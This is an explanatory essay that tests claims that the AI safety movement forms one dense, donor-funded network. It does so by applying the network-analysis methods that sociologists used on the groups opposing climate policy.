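# Measuring the AI industry's political network by the standard applied to AI safety

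## What is the claim that AI safety is one dense network?

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including harm that people could no longer stop. In the United States it is also a political cause. Foundations pay for research and for fellowships in Congress, nonprofits campaign for new laws, and political committees spend money to elect candidates who favour regulation. Critics say that these groups form one dense network, in which the same few donors fund them all, the same people move from one group to another, and the AI company Anthropic stands to profit from the resulting rules.

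A second set of organisations opposes such rules and also has donors, think tanks and political committees. By December 2026, nobody had published the same network measurements for both sets.

### The two sides and their money

The AI safety network here means the funders, nonprofits, fellowships, companies and political committees that favour binding safeguards on advanced AI. Its largest grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which mostly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes a Coefficient Giving spokesperson as saying that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also "poses some unprecedented risks", and that the organisation supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude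 models, uses similar language. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, an advocacy group it describes as nonpartisan, which it says educates the public and works with politicians of either party who are serious about safeguards (Anthropic, 2026).

The industry and accelerationist network includes the investors, companies, political committees, trade associations and think tanks that oppose strict AI regulation or want federal law to override state rules. Accelerationists want technology to advance as fast as possible. The network's best-known committee, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Hashim and Irwin write for Transformer, a publication whose primary funder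 is Coefficient Giving, so they write from the opposing side.

People on this side describe themselves as defenders of growth and American leadership. Unleash Prosperity, whose report Fox Business covered in *AI could unleash ‘single greatest productivity revolution’ if Washington avoids overreach*, argues that AI could raise living standards unless Washington slows it with premature regulation. Nathan Leamer runs Build American AI, an advocacy group with ties to Leading the Future. He told the New York Post, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, that the people "pushing AI doomerism" have no regard for the main consequence, which is that America falls behind in the AI race.

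Critics use the labels "doomer", meaning someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, and "effective altruist". Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophical movement whose followers use evidence and arithmetic to work out how to do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded a pledge to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. Many followers came to think that AI might destroy humanity, and many of them took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

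Two American legal forms come up often in this dispute. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates and must disclose its donors. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit named after a section of the tax code, which may do political work and need not disclose its donors publicly.

When a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing names the nonprofit as the donor but doesn't show who funded the nonprofit. *The Influence Machine* estimates that at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors went through Public First Action to super PACs. That sum should not include Anthropic's own gifts, because the company barred their use in elections. Individuals also give "hard money" directly to candidates' campaigns, within legal limits. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may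 be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that employees of the leading AI companies give enough of it to matter in close congressional races. Any map of this money will therefore be much more detailed for some donations than for others.

### How the charge took shape

In 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which is still among the most detailed reporting behind the claim. It mainly described how a foundation's money helped place fellows in congressional offices. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first cohort of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology fellows in government. A 1970 statute lets such nonprofits pay the fellows' salaries. By the time of the story, each of the three senators who led on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then majority leader,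 had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had just proposed a licensing regime for AI, and his Horizon fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

Alongside the fellowships, Open Philanthropy made grants to think tanks. It gave the RAND Corporation $15.5 million in two grants in the spring of 2023. It had already given Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $97 million, $55 million of it before the center's launch in 2019 and the rest in 2021. Open Philanthropy also had ties to AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, a senior officer at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president and had once shared a home with Anthropic's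 chief executive.

The critics in that story were mostly academics who wanted more regulation of existing AI. Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from bias, privacy and copyright, and that licences would protect the leading companies. Mike Levine replied for Open Philanthropy that it took no part in choosing, training or placing Horizon's fellows, and that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risk. He did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

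Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, extended the claim from one foundation's grantees to the whole field. In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, she described a well-oiled "x-risk" machine (short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something close to it) and put effective altruist funding for it at half a billion dollars since 2014. Two years later, she mapped hundreds of organisations and put the total at more than $1 billion. Roytburg reports that she traces much of that money to Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was later convicted of fraud. She concludes that the movement is "top down" and has no grassroots.

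David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, gave the idea its slogan in November 2025, when he cited Weiss-Blatt's research in a post on X and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for American distrust of AI. He cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. The polling cannot show that grants to nonprofits caused the gap, because the two countries also differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about.

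The largest figures come from *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report released in late April 2026 by the Bull Moose Project, a populist-conservative policy group in Washington. The report describes a small network of effective altruist "megadonors" and people around Anthropic who have already "deployed" $5.9 billion and publicly committed another $37.8 billion. It names Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings as funders.

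By September the Pentagon had taken up the charge. One of its accounts posted "Americanism, not effective altruism," and Forlini collects similar remarks from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Under Secretary Emil Michael. That month *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (Foundation for Freedom Online, 2026) made the charge against outside evaluators of AI models, especially a nonprofit called METR, and likened them to the experts who advised social media companies on disinformation. In October *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), published in a student newspaper, went further and alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown.

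### What the $43 billion counts

Bull Moose's two main figures add up to $43.7 billion, and $37.8 billion of that, or 86%, is money that nobody had yet given away. It represents a promise by Anthropic's seven co-founders to donate 80% of their wealth, which Fortune (2026) also reports. None of them promised a dollar amount. The $37.8 billion matches an estimate in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, which came out some weeks before the Bull Moose report. Forbes had guessed that each founder held about 1.8% of the company, which investors had just valued at $380 billion. Eighty per cent of each founder's stake is a little under $5.5 billion. Transformer gave this as $5.4 billion, and seven times that is $37.8 billion, so the Bull Moose figure matches even in the rounding.

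So the number moves with the price of Anthropic's shares. If the company doubles in value, the "pipeline" doubles, though nobody has promised anything more. Transformer also warned that the money might never arrive, and that donors who rely on advisers such as Coefficient Giving or the charity evaluator GiveWell may end up paying for malaria nets. (Transformer has an interest here, given who funds it, but anyone can check the multiplication.)

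Of the $5.9 billion already spent, about $3.9 billion is Coefficient Giving's grants, which looks like everything the organisation had ever given to any cause. Transformer described $37.8 billion as nearly ten times Coefficient's giving over its entire history, which implies a lifetime total of about $3.9 billion. The Chronicle of Philanthropy put the total at more than $4 billion, spread over global health, animal rights, AI safety and the effective altruism community. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* gives a higher figure, $7 billion, and calls the organisation a major force in public health and animal welfare.

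The grant list that Open Philanthropy published under its old name mixes AI with other causes. It includes $3.6 million to MIT for research on AI trends, $600,000 for farm animal welfare in Asia, and $194,920 for an assessment of air quality grants. Weiss-Blatt, a critic of these donors, counted "more than $1 billion" for AI risk from all of them together. That would be roughly a sixth of Bull Moose's $5.9 billion, or somewhat more.

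The political money is harder to pin down because accounts of it disagree. Bull Moose's summary gives combined political giving of over $611 million, with 99.8% going to Democrats. In the press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, Buzzetti applies the same 99.8% to a different and surely smaller pool, the donations of Anthropic's founders, board and employees. The New York Post, as quoted by Pixel Envy, said the $611 million went to candidates, dark money groups and AI safety organisations. On any of these readings, the gifts are sorted by party, without regard to AI. The total includes Moskovitz's $135 million in political donations whatever his motive, and a donor who cares mainly about abortion or taxes would raise it as much as one who backs the sponsor of an AI bill. Buzzetti goes further than the summary, saying that the whole $6 billion went to support "Democrats and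 left-wing causes", a description that would have to cover malaria nets.

Bankman-Fried's place on the list is also a problem, but for a different reason. Whatever his past grants achieved, he is no longer a source of funds. His giving ended when FTX collapsed in 2022, and recipients of his foundation's grants then faced demands to return the money.

The $43 billion figure is not an estimate of what anyone has spent on AI policy, but the network still isn't small. Coefficient's AI grants are large for nonprofit advocacy, and a founders' pledge worth tens of billions would change the field even if most of the money went elsewhere.

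The same questions apply to the accuser, the Bull Moose Project. According to Pixel Envy, it shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which President Trump's former chief of staff oversees and to which Trump gave $1 million. In its *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026* (2026), the group thanks "supporters" for its expansion without naming them. These facts place the group on the pro-Trump right, but they do not show that the AI industry funds it. Neither source names an AI company or investor among its donors.

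Some of Bull Moose's positions would be surprising from a group with such backing. In the same quarter it applauded the return of the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, an antitrust bill aimed at the largest technology platforms, and praised a court ruling in favour of a Texas law on app stores. Pixel Envy puts Bull Moose on OpenAI's side of what it calls a proxy battle, but that is a judgement about whose policy the report helps.

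### Four claims inside one charge

"One dense network" runs together four claims, which call for different evidence:

1. The groups have many ties to one another.
2. A few funders supply most of the money.
3. The network has ties to companies that stand to gain from what it proposes.
4. Its members coordinate in secret.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, two charities may depend on the same foundation but have no contact with each other, while small groups with fifty different donors may meet every week.

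The claim about many ties is the one that the word "dense" properly belongs to. In network analysis a node is a person or organisation on the map, and a tie is a recorded link between two nodes, such as a grant or a shared director. Density is the share of all possible ties that exist. Among n nodes there are n(n−1)/2 possible pairs, so a network with m ties has

density = 2m / (n(n−1)).

If a foundation gives money to a fellowship, a think tank, a model evaluator and a journalism charity, the network has five nodes and ten possible ties. Four of the ties exist, so the density is 2 × 4 / (5 × 4), or 0.4. If the think tank and the evaluator also share a director, there are five ties and the density is 0.5.

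In a grant network, donors and recipients are different kinds of node. A network with ties only between the two kinds is called a two-mode network. Researchers often turn it into a network of organisations alone by linking any two that share a donor or a person, a step they call projection. Projecting the network of four grantees above removes the foundation and creates all six possible ties between the grantees. This raises the density of a rather sparse network to 1, the maximum, without any change in the grants or any new contact between the grantees.

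The effect grows quickly with the number of grantees. One donor with k grantees produces k(k−1)/2 ties by projection, so a foundation that funds a hundred groups yields 4,950 ties among them. A map built this way will look dense wherever there is a big foundation, in any field. Without projection, a large field tends to look sparse. Three hundred organisations have 44,850 possible ties, and if each worked with ten others, the density would be about 0.03.

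Weiss-Blatt's map includes university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs. Roytburg notes that these share similar language but do not necessarily coordinate, and shared language is not a tie in the sense above. It is also unclear who belongs on the map. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a declaration of AI policy priorities whose signatories included labour unions and a conservative think tank, and adds that these new allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. Including the unions would make the network bigger and probably looser. Since adding organisations to raise the total usually lowers the density, critics usually have to choose between claiming a tight network and claiming a huge total.

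The claim that AI safety's money comes from few funders has the best support so far. In an October 2025 post quoted by Transformer, Coefficient Giving conceded that it holds "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and asked other donors to contribute. Pirate Wires, a hostile outlet, reports that six grantmakers linked to effective altruism gave $1.25 billion in 2025, though that total covers all their giving, not just AI. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* traces money from Coefficient to the press through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer and pays the salaries of fellows in newsrooms such as Bloomberg and The Guardian for up to two years.

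AI safety's ties to companies that stand to gain are on record, but people dispute the gain. Bass (2026), in a widely cited version of the argument on X, calls the arrangement the "Anthropic Network". He says Moskovitz placed Anthropic stock in the Good Ventures Foundation, the stock rose from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about sixteen months, and the foundation funds most of the field. He concludes that groups that depend on the foundation's grants need Anthropic to succeed.

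Moskovitz told Politico in 2023 that any returns on the investment would go back into philanthropy. That answers a suspicion of personal greed, but it doesn't answer Bass's point and arguably confirms it, since the grant budget then rises with the share price. Bass overreaches in saying that METR is on Anthropic's payroll. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. A funder's shareholding is a conflict of interest, but a weaker one than a salary.

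The critics also disagree about what the companies gain. Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules that would hobble its competitors. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the digital-rights group AlgorithmWatch, compares the AI industry with the tobacco companies of the 1950s and argues that it uses talk of future risks to fend off regulation. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, complains that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies to oppose them. The same ties cannot easily both bring about and prevent the same regulation. To test the claim, critics would have to specify which rule the ties are supposed to affect and which company is supposed to profit.

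Secret coordination is the most serious of the four claims and has the least evidence. Evidence for it would be something like a joint plan, an instruction from a funder, or an agreement to conceal who was behind a campaign. Wang mostly offers biographical details. His main example is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026 in which 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. Wang shows that one Guidelight leader has had an account on an effective altruist forum since 2015 and once worked for a foundation that took FTX money, and that another donated to a political committee funded mainly by Public First Action.

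These ties belong on a map of the network, but they are little evidence of secrecy, because the letter had openly credited both nonprofits with organisational support. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) makes a similar case about the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 with a public warning. Goertzel, an AI researcher, argues that Coxon belonged to an organised ideological group before taking the job and that a "well orchestrated" media strategy lay behind the resignation, but grants that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt.

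The closest thing to documentary evidence for the claim is an email that Politico reported on in 2023. Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, sent a detailed proposal for AI licensing to members of another philanthropic network. He said that about forty congressional staff from both parties had seen it, and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND's spokesperson confirmed the email and explained that the draft was not yet final. Alstott was lobbying privately, and his employer had just received a large grant from a foundation with an interest in the subject. But policy proposals commonly circulate in Washington this way, and one email is not enough to establish how the whole field behaves.

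### Dense compared with what?

A density of 0.4 can be called high or low only in comparison with another network. The same is true of six grantmakers, or of a dozen or so fellows spread across Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. But Weiss-Blatt and Bull Moose both mapped only the AI safety side.

Politico's story includes comparisons with other groups, but only in passing, and none of the people who made them had counted the ties on either side. Venkatasubramanian said that Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook" as Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, who had recently built an influence network in Washington. If so, the pattern is not unique to AI safety. Levine and Zwetsloot pointed to other organizations that fund technology fellows in Congress, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Raji called the effective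 altruists "much more coordinated", but she was comparing them with a loose alliance of civil rights and consumer groups that had far less money, not with the technology industry.

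## How did researchers map the groups opposing climate policy?

Sociologists faced the same questions when they studied the American think tanks, trade associations and foundations that cast doubt on climate science and resisted limits on emissions. They call these groups the climate change counter-movement. A counter-movement is an organised effort to stop the changes that a social movement seeks. Robert Brulle, then at Drexel University, and Justin Farrell of Yale listed the groups' grants, board seats and documents, with Brulle tracing the funding and Farrell mostly studying the people and what they wrote.

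Both studies relied largely on American tax filings. Nonprofits on both sides of the AI dispute file the same forms, so much of the method carries over. The industry and accelerationist network is the natural counterpart to the groups opposing climate policy, since both resist regulation, but a grant to METR can be counted in the same way as a grant to the Heritage Foundation.

### Following the grants

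For *Institutionalizing delay* (2014), Brulle compiled a list of 118 organisations from earlier studies of organised climate denial. He then looked for their finances in tax returns and in the records of the Foundation Center, which catalogues grants, and found usable data for 91. The final sample was 5,299 grants, worth $558 million, from 140 foundations between 2003 and 2010, according to *Not Just the Koch Brothers*, Drexel University's press release for the paper.

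This is a two-mode network of foundations and recipients. Brulle used two measures to rank the donors:

relative node strength = money the donor gave / all money given in the network

relative node degree = the donor's ties / all ties in the network

A donor's relative strength is its share of the money, and its relative degree is its share of the funding ties. A donor can be high on one and low on the other. Suppose one donor gives $900,000 to a single think tank and another gives $10,000 to each of nine. The first has a relative strength of 0.91 and a relative degree of 0.1, while the second has 0.09 and 0.9. The claim that a few rich people pay for a movement is about strength, and the claim that one foundation funds every group in it is about degree.

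Brulle found that the donors and recipients formed a single connected network, meaning that a path of grants linked any one of them to any other. This is weak evidence of a tight movement, because a network can be connected with very few ties. The 140 foundations and 91 recipients could have 12,740 ties between them, but 230, or less than 2%, are enough to connect them all. One donor that gives to nearly every recipient will link most of the network.

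In 2003, Donors Trust and its affiliate, Donors Capital Fund, supplied 3.3% of the foundation money for groups opposing climate policy. In 2010 they supplied 23.7% and gave to 35 of the 51 recipients, or 69% of the ties they could have had.

But Donors Trust passes on other people's money. It runs donor-advised funds, accounts that let people give money, take the tax deduction immediately and recommend later which charities should get it. Tax records list the grants as coming from Donors Trust and don't identify the original donors, so two think tanks that received its grants may or may not have been funded by the same person.

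The Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank in Washington, later published figures on grants from sponsors of donor-advised funds to groups it listed as "climate disinformation organizations". Donors Trust ranked third from 2020 to 2022, with $181 million, behind the National Philanthropic Trust with $243 million and the Schwab Charitable Fund with $213 million. Donors Trust has a political character, since it serves conservatives, but Schwab's fund is a financial service for people with investments. A map linking every group that received a grant from Schwab's fund would mostly show which financial firm the donors use.

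The grants Brulle counted also made up a small part of the groups' budgets. They totalled $558 million over eight years, about 8% of the 91 organisations' combined income, which Drexel University puts at just over $900 million a year. Many of the organisations are general conservative think tanks that also work on taxes, schools and foreign policy, so their combined income is not a budget for fighting climate policy. The Bull Moose Project's total for effective altruist money has the same problem.

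### Most of the money has no name on it

Brulle, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *Obstructing action*, doubled the period to sixteen years (2003 to 2018) and started with a much longer list of organisations. They gathered 508 candidates from Brulle's and Farrell's earlier lists, a doctoral thesis, the American members of two associations of free-market think tanks, and the website DeSmog, whose editors list organisations they regard as climate deniers. Coders reviewed the candidates and kept 128. The team then found that 3,787 foundations had made 49,354 grants, worth $2.65 billion in total, to 116 of these organisations.

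The top 1% of grantmakers gave 67% of that money, and seven organisations received half of it. The three largest recipients were the American Enterprise Institute, the Heritage Foundation and the Hoover Institution, as in 2014.

The top 1%'s share depends on how many small foundations are counted, though. One per cent of 3,787 is about 37 foundations. Donors Trust and its affiliate lead with 13.7%, and *Who's Funding the Climate Counter-Movement?*, an article for people in philanthropy, lists the next nine donors at between 2% and 4% each. Together, the ten biggest account for a little over a third. If the team had left out the 2,787 smallest foundations, the top 1% would have been roughly those ten, and its share would have fallen by nearly half with no change in what anyone gave. The share of the top five or top ten donors is a safer measure for comparing two networks of different sizes.

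The paper does not report a density, but its totals set an upper limit. There are 439,292 possible ties between 3,787 foundations and 116 recipients. Even if every grant had linked a different foundation and recipient, the density could not exceed 11%. The true figure must be well below that, because foundations give to the same groups year after year. The same calculation with the 2014 totals gives a limit of 42%, mostly because the later study included thousands of small foundations.

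The published diagram makes the network look far denser than 11%. It leaves out every foundation and recipient with less than 1% of the grants, which removes most of the loosely connected members. It also shows all the unidentified money as one large node, although Brulle and colleagues say the money came from many anonymous donors.

That node is large because the tax records do not name most of the donors. The organisations took in $9.77 billion in contributions over the sixteen years, and the team could not identify the source of 74% of it. A charity must report what it receives, but it need not name its donors in the public version of its return. Researchers can trace a gift mainly when the giver is a foundation that publishes its grants. Adding the money from Donors Trust, whose givers are also anonymous, raises the untraceable share to nearly 78%, which is probably why the paper also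 puts it at "over three-quarters".

Brulle and colleagues acknowledge that some of the unidentified funding could come from small donations. Brulle suspects that rich individuals gave large sums, but said in *Who's Funding the Climate Counter-Movement?* that "there's no way to prove it". The unidentified share ranged from 25% to 100% across the organisations, including those that hardly mentioned climate, and did not correlate strongly with how much of a group's output dealt with the subject. This counts against the idea that anonymous donors were hiding climate work in particular.

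The Climate Social Science Network, a research network to which Brulle belongs, described the study less carefully in its announcement, *Obstructing action* (2021), which says that anonymous donations fund the vast majority of climate obstruction in the United States. The study measured contributions to organisations that do other things besides obstruction, and it warns readers that these contributions are not the same as funding for obstruction.

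To see how much the difference matters, the team tried to estimate what the groups spent on climate alone. They downloaded more than 615,000 documents from the groups' websites and sorted them with a topic model, a statistical method that finds sets of words often used together and treats each set as a subject. They fitted the model on a sample of 20,000 documents and applied it to the rest. If climate or energy was the leading subject in 10% of a group's documents for a given year, they assigned 10% of that year's spending to climate.

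The researchers arrived at an average of $36 million a year, out of $616 million in yearly contributions. The paper describes this as about 8% of the funding, though it is closer to 6%. By either figure, more than 90% of the contributions went to something other than climate, so it would be a mistake to count the full $616 million as climate money.

The method assumes that a page on climate costs as much as a page on anything else. But a lawsuit or a private meeting with a senator may cost a great deal and leave no web page, and *Who's Funding the Climate Counter-Movement?* points out that the estimate could be "completely wrong for any single organization". The method still shows a decline that total contributions would hide. Contributions in 2018, at $808 million, were almost level with 2012, while estimated spending on climate had fallen from its 2012 peak of $57 million.

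By this estimate, about 60% of the climate spending came from the 20% of organisations with the biggest budgets, such as Heritage and the Cato Institute, although climate made up only about 8% of these organisations' output. Much of the rest came from mid-sized groups such as the Committee for a Constructive Tomorrow, many of which work on little else. A large general think tank can therefore matter more to a cause than a group devoted to it. This is also relevant to AI, because few of the think tanks that work on AI work only on AI.

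Grants alone do not show whether the large donors plan together. The paper describes a cohesive network of organisations that "work collectively" on a consistent message, and cites earlier research on how family foundations coordinate conservatives. In *Who's Funding the Climate Counter-Movement?*, Brulle, who had by then traced some fifty thousand grants, said he believed that a small group of long-term funders sets the agenda for everyone else, but called this his conjecture.

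### Following the people

Farrell (2015), in *Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement*, built a different two-mode network, of 4,556 people with ties to 164 organisations. The ties include board seats and many looser links, which he describes as social, political, economic and scientific. In any field, such a broad definition yields more ties than a count of board seats would.

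Roston (2015), in *Unearthing America's Deep Network of Climate Change Deniers*, reports that Farrell stripped out titles and middle initials and corrected misspellings by hand for all 4,556 names. Otherwise, a computer would count "Dr. John Q. Doe" on one board and "John Doe" on another as two people and miss the link between the boards. Careless matching can also merge two people who share a name, which creates links that do not exist.

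Farrell then projected this into a network of organisations alone, which had no separate pieces. A denser region lay in the middle, with more loosely connected groups around it. He doesn't give a density for the whole, and he compares organisations inside the network with one another. For that he used betweenness centrality, which measures how often a node lies on the shortest route between two others:

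betweenness of v = the sum, over all pairs s and t, of σ(s,t | v) / σ(s,t)

Here σ(s,t) is the number of shortest paths between s and t, and σ(s,t | v) is how many of them pass through v. In the density example above, a foundation has four grantees. The grantees form six pairs, and the only path between any pair runs through the foundation, so its betweenness is 6 and every grantee's is 0. If the think tank and the evaluator come to share a director, they have a direct tie, and the foundation's score falls to 5. Projection removes the foundation and ties all four grantees directly to one another, so every score is 0. A betweenness score therefore depends on which network the researcher chose to draw.

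For each organisation, Farrell checked tax data to see whether it had received any money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family foundations between 1993 and 2013. Those that had were significantly more central (P < 0.01, meaning chance alone would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time). Neither an organisation's total assets nor the amount these funders gave it made a significant difference to its centrality. Farrell interprets receiving any of this money as a sign that an organisation had entered a smaller circle of influence.

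The data can't show that the funding came before the connections. ExxonMobil and the Kochs may have sought out groups that were already well connected, or a well-connected director may have brought in both the contacts and the money. Farrell pooled twenty years of ties and recorded funding as a yes or a no, so we can't compare a group's ties before and after it was funded. He also writes that central organisations have greater influence over "flows of resources, communication, and the production of contrarian information", but he did not observe those flows. Betweenness describes a position from which a group could have such influence.

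Farrell explained his choice of these two funders to Roston, calling them "reliable indicators" of a much larger corporate effort. ExxonMobil's spokesman denied that the company funds climate denial and pointed to the $100 million it had committed to a Stanford energy project. In the 2021 grant data, which cover a somewhat different period and roster, the Koch foundations account for only about 2% of identified grant money and ExxonMobil's foundation for about 1%. These small shares fit Farrell's finding that the amount did not matter, but they also suggest that a grant from either funder may mostly mark a group as established and respectable among conservatives. Such a group would probably hold a central position whoever funded it.

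A grant and a shared board member can also reflect the same relationship. In *Where Ideology Meets Private Interest*, Hall, Loy and colleagues (2024) combined boards, grants and texts in a single public dataset and found that foundations gave more often, and in larger sums, to nonprofits with which they shared a board member. If a map counts grants and shared directors as separate ties, the relationship between a foundation and a grantee appears twice when one of the foundation's trustees sits on the grantee's board. Open Philanthropy's relationship with OpenAI would also appear twice, because Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board after Open Philanthropy gave it a grant.

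### Comparing the words

Farrell also looked at language, because a network of people shows little about whether anyone listened to them. He collected 40,785 texts on climate change that the organisations produced between 1993 and 2013, totalling more than 39 million words. He compared them with 14,943 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Times* and *USA Today*, 1,930 texts from US presidents, and 7,786 from the floor of Congress.

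He reduced each text to a row of word counts, after removing common words such as "the" and cutting the others to their stems, so that "warming" and "warmed" count as one. A technique called latent semantic analysis then compressed the rows, so that words which tend to occur in the same texts also count as related. Finally he compared the texts in pairs by cosine similarity:

cos(A, B) = A·B / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

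The top of the fraction multiplies the two texts' counts for each word and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for length. Suppose a press release uses "climate", "cost" and "uncertain" 2, 1 and 2 times, and a news story uses them 1, 2 and 2 times. The top is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Each text has a length of 3, so the bottom is 3 × 3 = 9 and the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. Texts that share no words score 0.

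Similarity between the organisations' texts and the news rose over the period and mostly lay between 0.15 and 0.25. Similarity to presidents' language also rose, from a lower level. Farrell found no discernible growth in similarity to the language of Congress.

The method measures vocabulary rather than opinion, so an article that quotes a think tank at length to refute it will still score high. Farrell also compared texts from the same year, so the scores cannot show whether journalists adopted the think tanks' language or the think tanks were responding to news coverage, though both surely happened.

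He then tested which organisations' texts were most similar to the news, using regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with an outcome while holding the others fixed. In the model with all his controls, a tie to ExxonMobil or the Koch foundations was associated with a similarity score 3.29 points higher. (The scale must run to 100, since a cosine cannot exceed 1.) This is a fair-sized difference, given typical scores of 15 to 25. The differences between types of organisation were larger, with advocacy groups scoring 8.04 points higher and think tanks 4.28 points higher than the remaining types.

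Network centrality had no detectable effect (coefficient −0.10, standard error 0.21). Farrell nonetheless concludes that influence is about "network power" more than money, because he treats ties to the two funders as entry to the network's core. The regression supports a narrower reading, that a group's funders predict how much its language resembled the news and that its position in the network adds nothing detectable beyond that. Farrell never tested centrality without the funder ties, so some relationship might appear if he did.

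This may be the climate studies' most useful number for the AI dispute. People who call AI safety a dense network usually assume that density brings influence. In the best-known attempt to test a similar idea, position in the network did not predict the one kind of influence the researcher measured.

Farrell's companion paper, *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016), applied a topic model to the same corpus to compare what organisations with and without corporate funding wrote about. According to the World Economic Forum's summary (2015), certain themes became more dominant among the funded groups, including the idea that climate change is part of a natural cycle. Roston quotes Farrell's claim that corporate funding "influences the actual language and thematic content of polarizing discourse". "Influences" is too strong for a correlation, because companies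 may have funded groups that already wrote about these themes.

Farrell's design has one advantage over the maps of AI safety described earlier. Only some of the groups took the money, so Farrell could compare funded organisations with unfunded ones that shared their politics. Weiss-Blatt and Bull Moose make no such comparison, even within the network they describe. That would require finding AI safety groups without money from Coefficient Giving and checking whether they say anything different.

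Researchers who try to be more precise soon run out of data. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* tried to link specific claims to specific funding, using the ten donors with the most connections in Brulle's network. After merging his funding records with their texts, the researchers had 14 observations left.

### Who made the list?

All of these results depend on a list of organisations, and the later lists were built from earlier ones. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why some Americans remain skeptical about climate change* explains that Farrell took Brulle's 91 organisations and added 73 to reach 164. Brulle's team then drew on Farrell's list in 2021. *Who's Funding the Climate Counter-Movement?* presents the 2021 study as a replication, since a new team of students did the calculations and got nearly the same answer. This is good evidence that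 the first team made no major errors in its calculations. It is weaker evidence that the organisations were well chosen, because much of the list and half of the period were the same.

The lists also come largely from people who oppose the groups on them. DeSmog is a campaigning website, and the academics who drew up the earlier censuses openly regard the movement as harmful. That does not make the lists wrong, but they do need checking. Brulle and colleagues drew 508 candidates from sources such as critics' lists and the membership of conservative associations, and discarded most of them, reporting that 380 showed no engagement with climate change. A map of AI safety compiled from its critics' lists would need the same pruning, as would a map of accelerationists compiled by Transformer.

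The climate researchers had a fairly firm test of which groups to include. *Climate Policy Obstruction on the Right and the Far Right* (Plehwe, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) is a chapter in a volume that defines obstruction as intentional efforts to slow or block the policies that scientific consensus calls for. Anyone mapping AI will lack such a test, because there is no similar consensus on whether the United States should license large AI models.

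Selecting organisations by legal form can also distort a roster. The 2021 study kept only 501(c)(3) organisations, which are charities that can receive tax-deductible gifts, and 501(c)(4)s, because their tax returns allowed the team to collect income data. American trade associations normally fall under another section, 501(c)(6). When Hall and colleagues widened the search three years later, they found three communities in the counter-movement: conservative think tanks, oil and gas trade associations, and the trade associations of utilities, coal and manufacturing. The earlier rule was designed to find think tanks and was poorly suited to finding the other two. An AI map limited to charities would likewise omit the technology industry's trade associations and super PACs, making the industry side look smaller than it is.

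Hall and colleagues also found that groups far apart in the network of board members wrote differently about climate change. This is consistent with Farrell's null result for centrality. Groups that share board members tend to write alike, perhaps because like-minded people join the same boards, but newspapers don't necessarily use similar language.

### The side nobody counted

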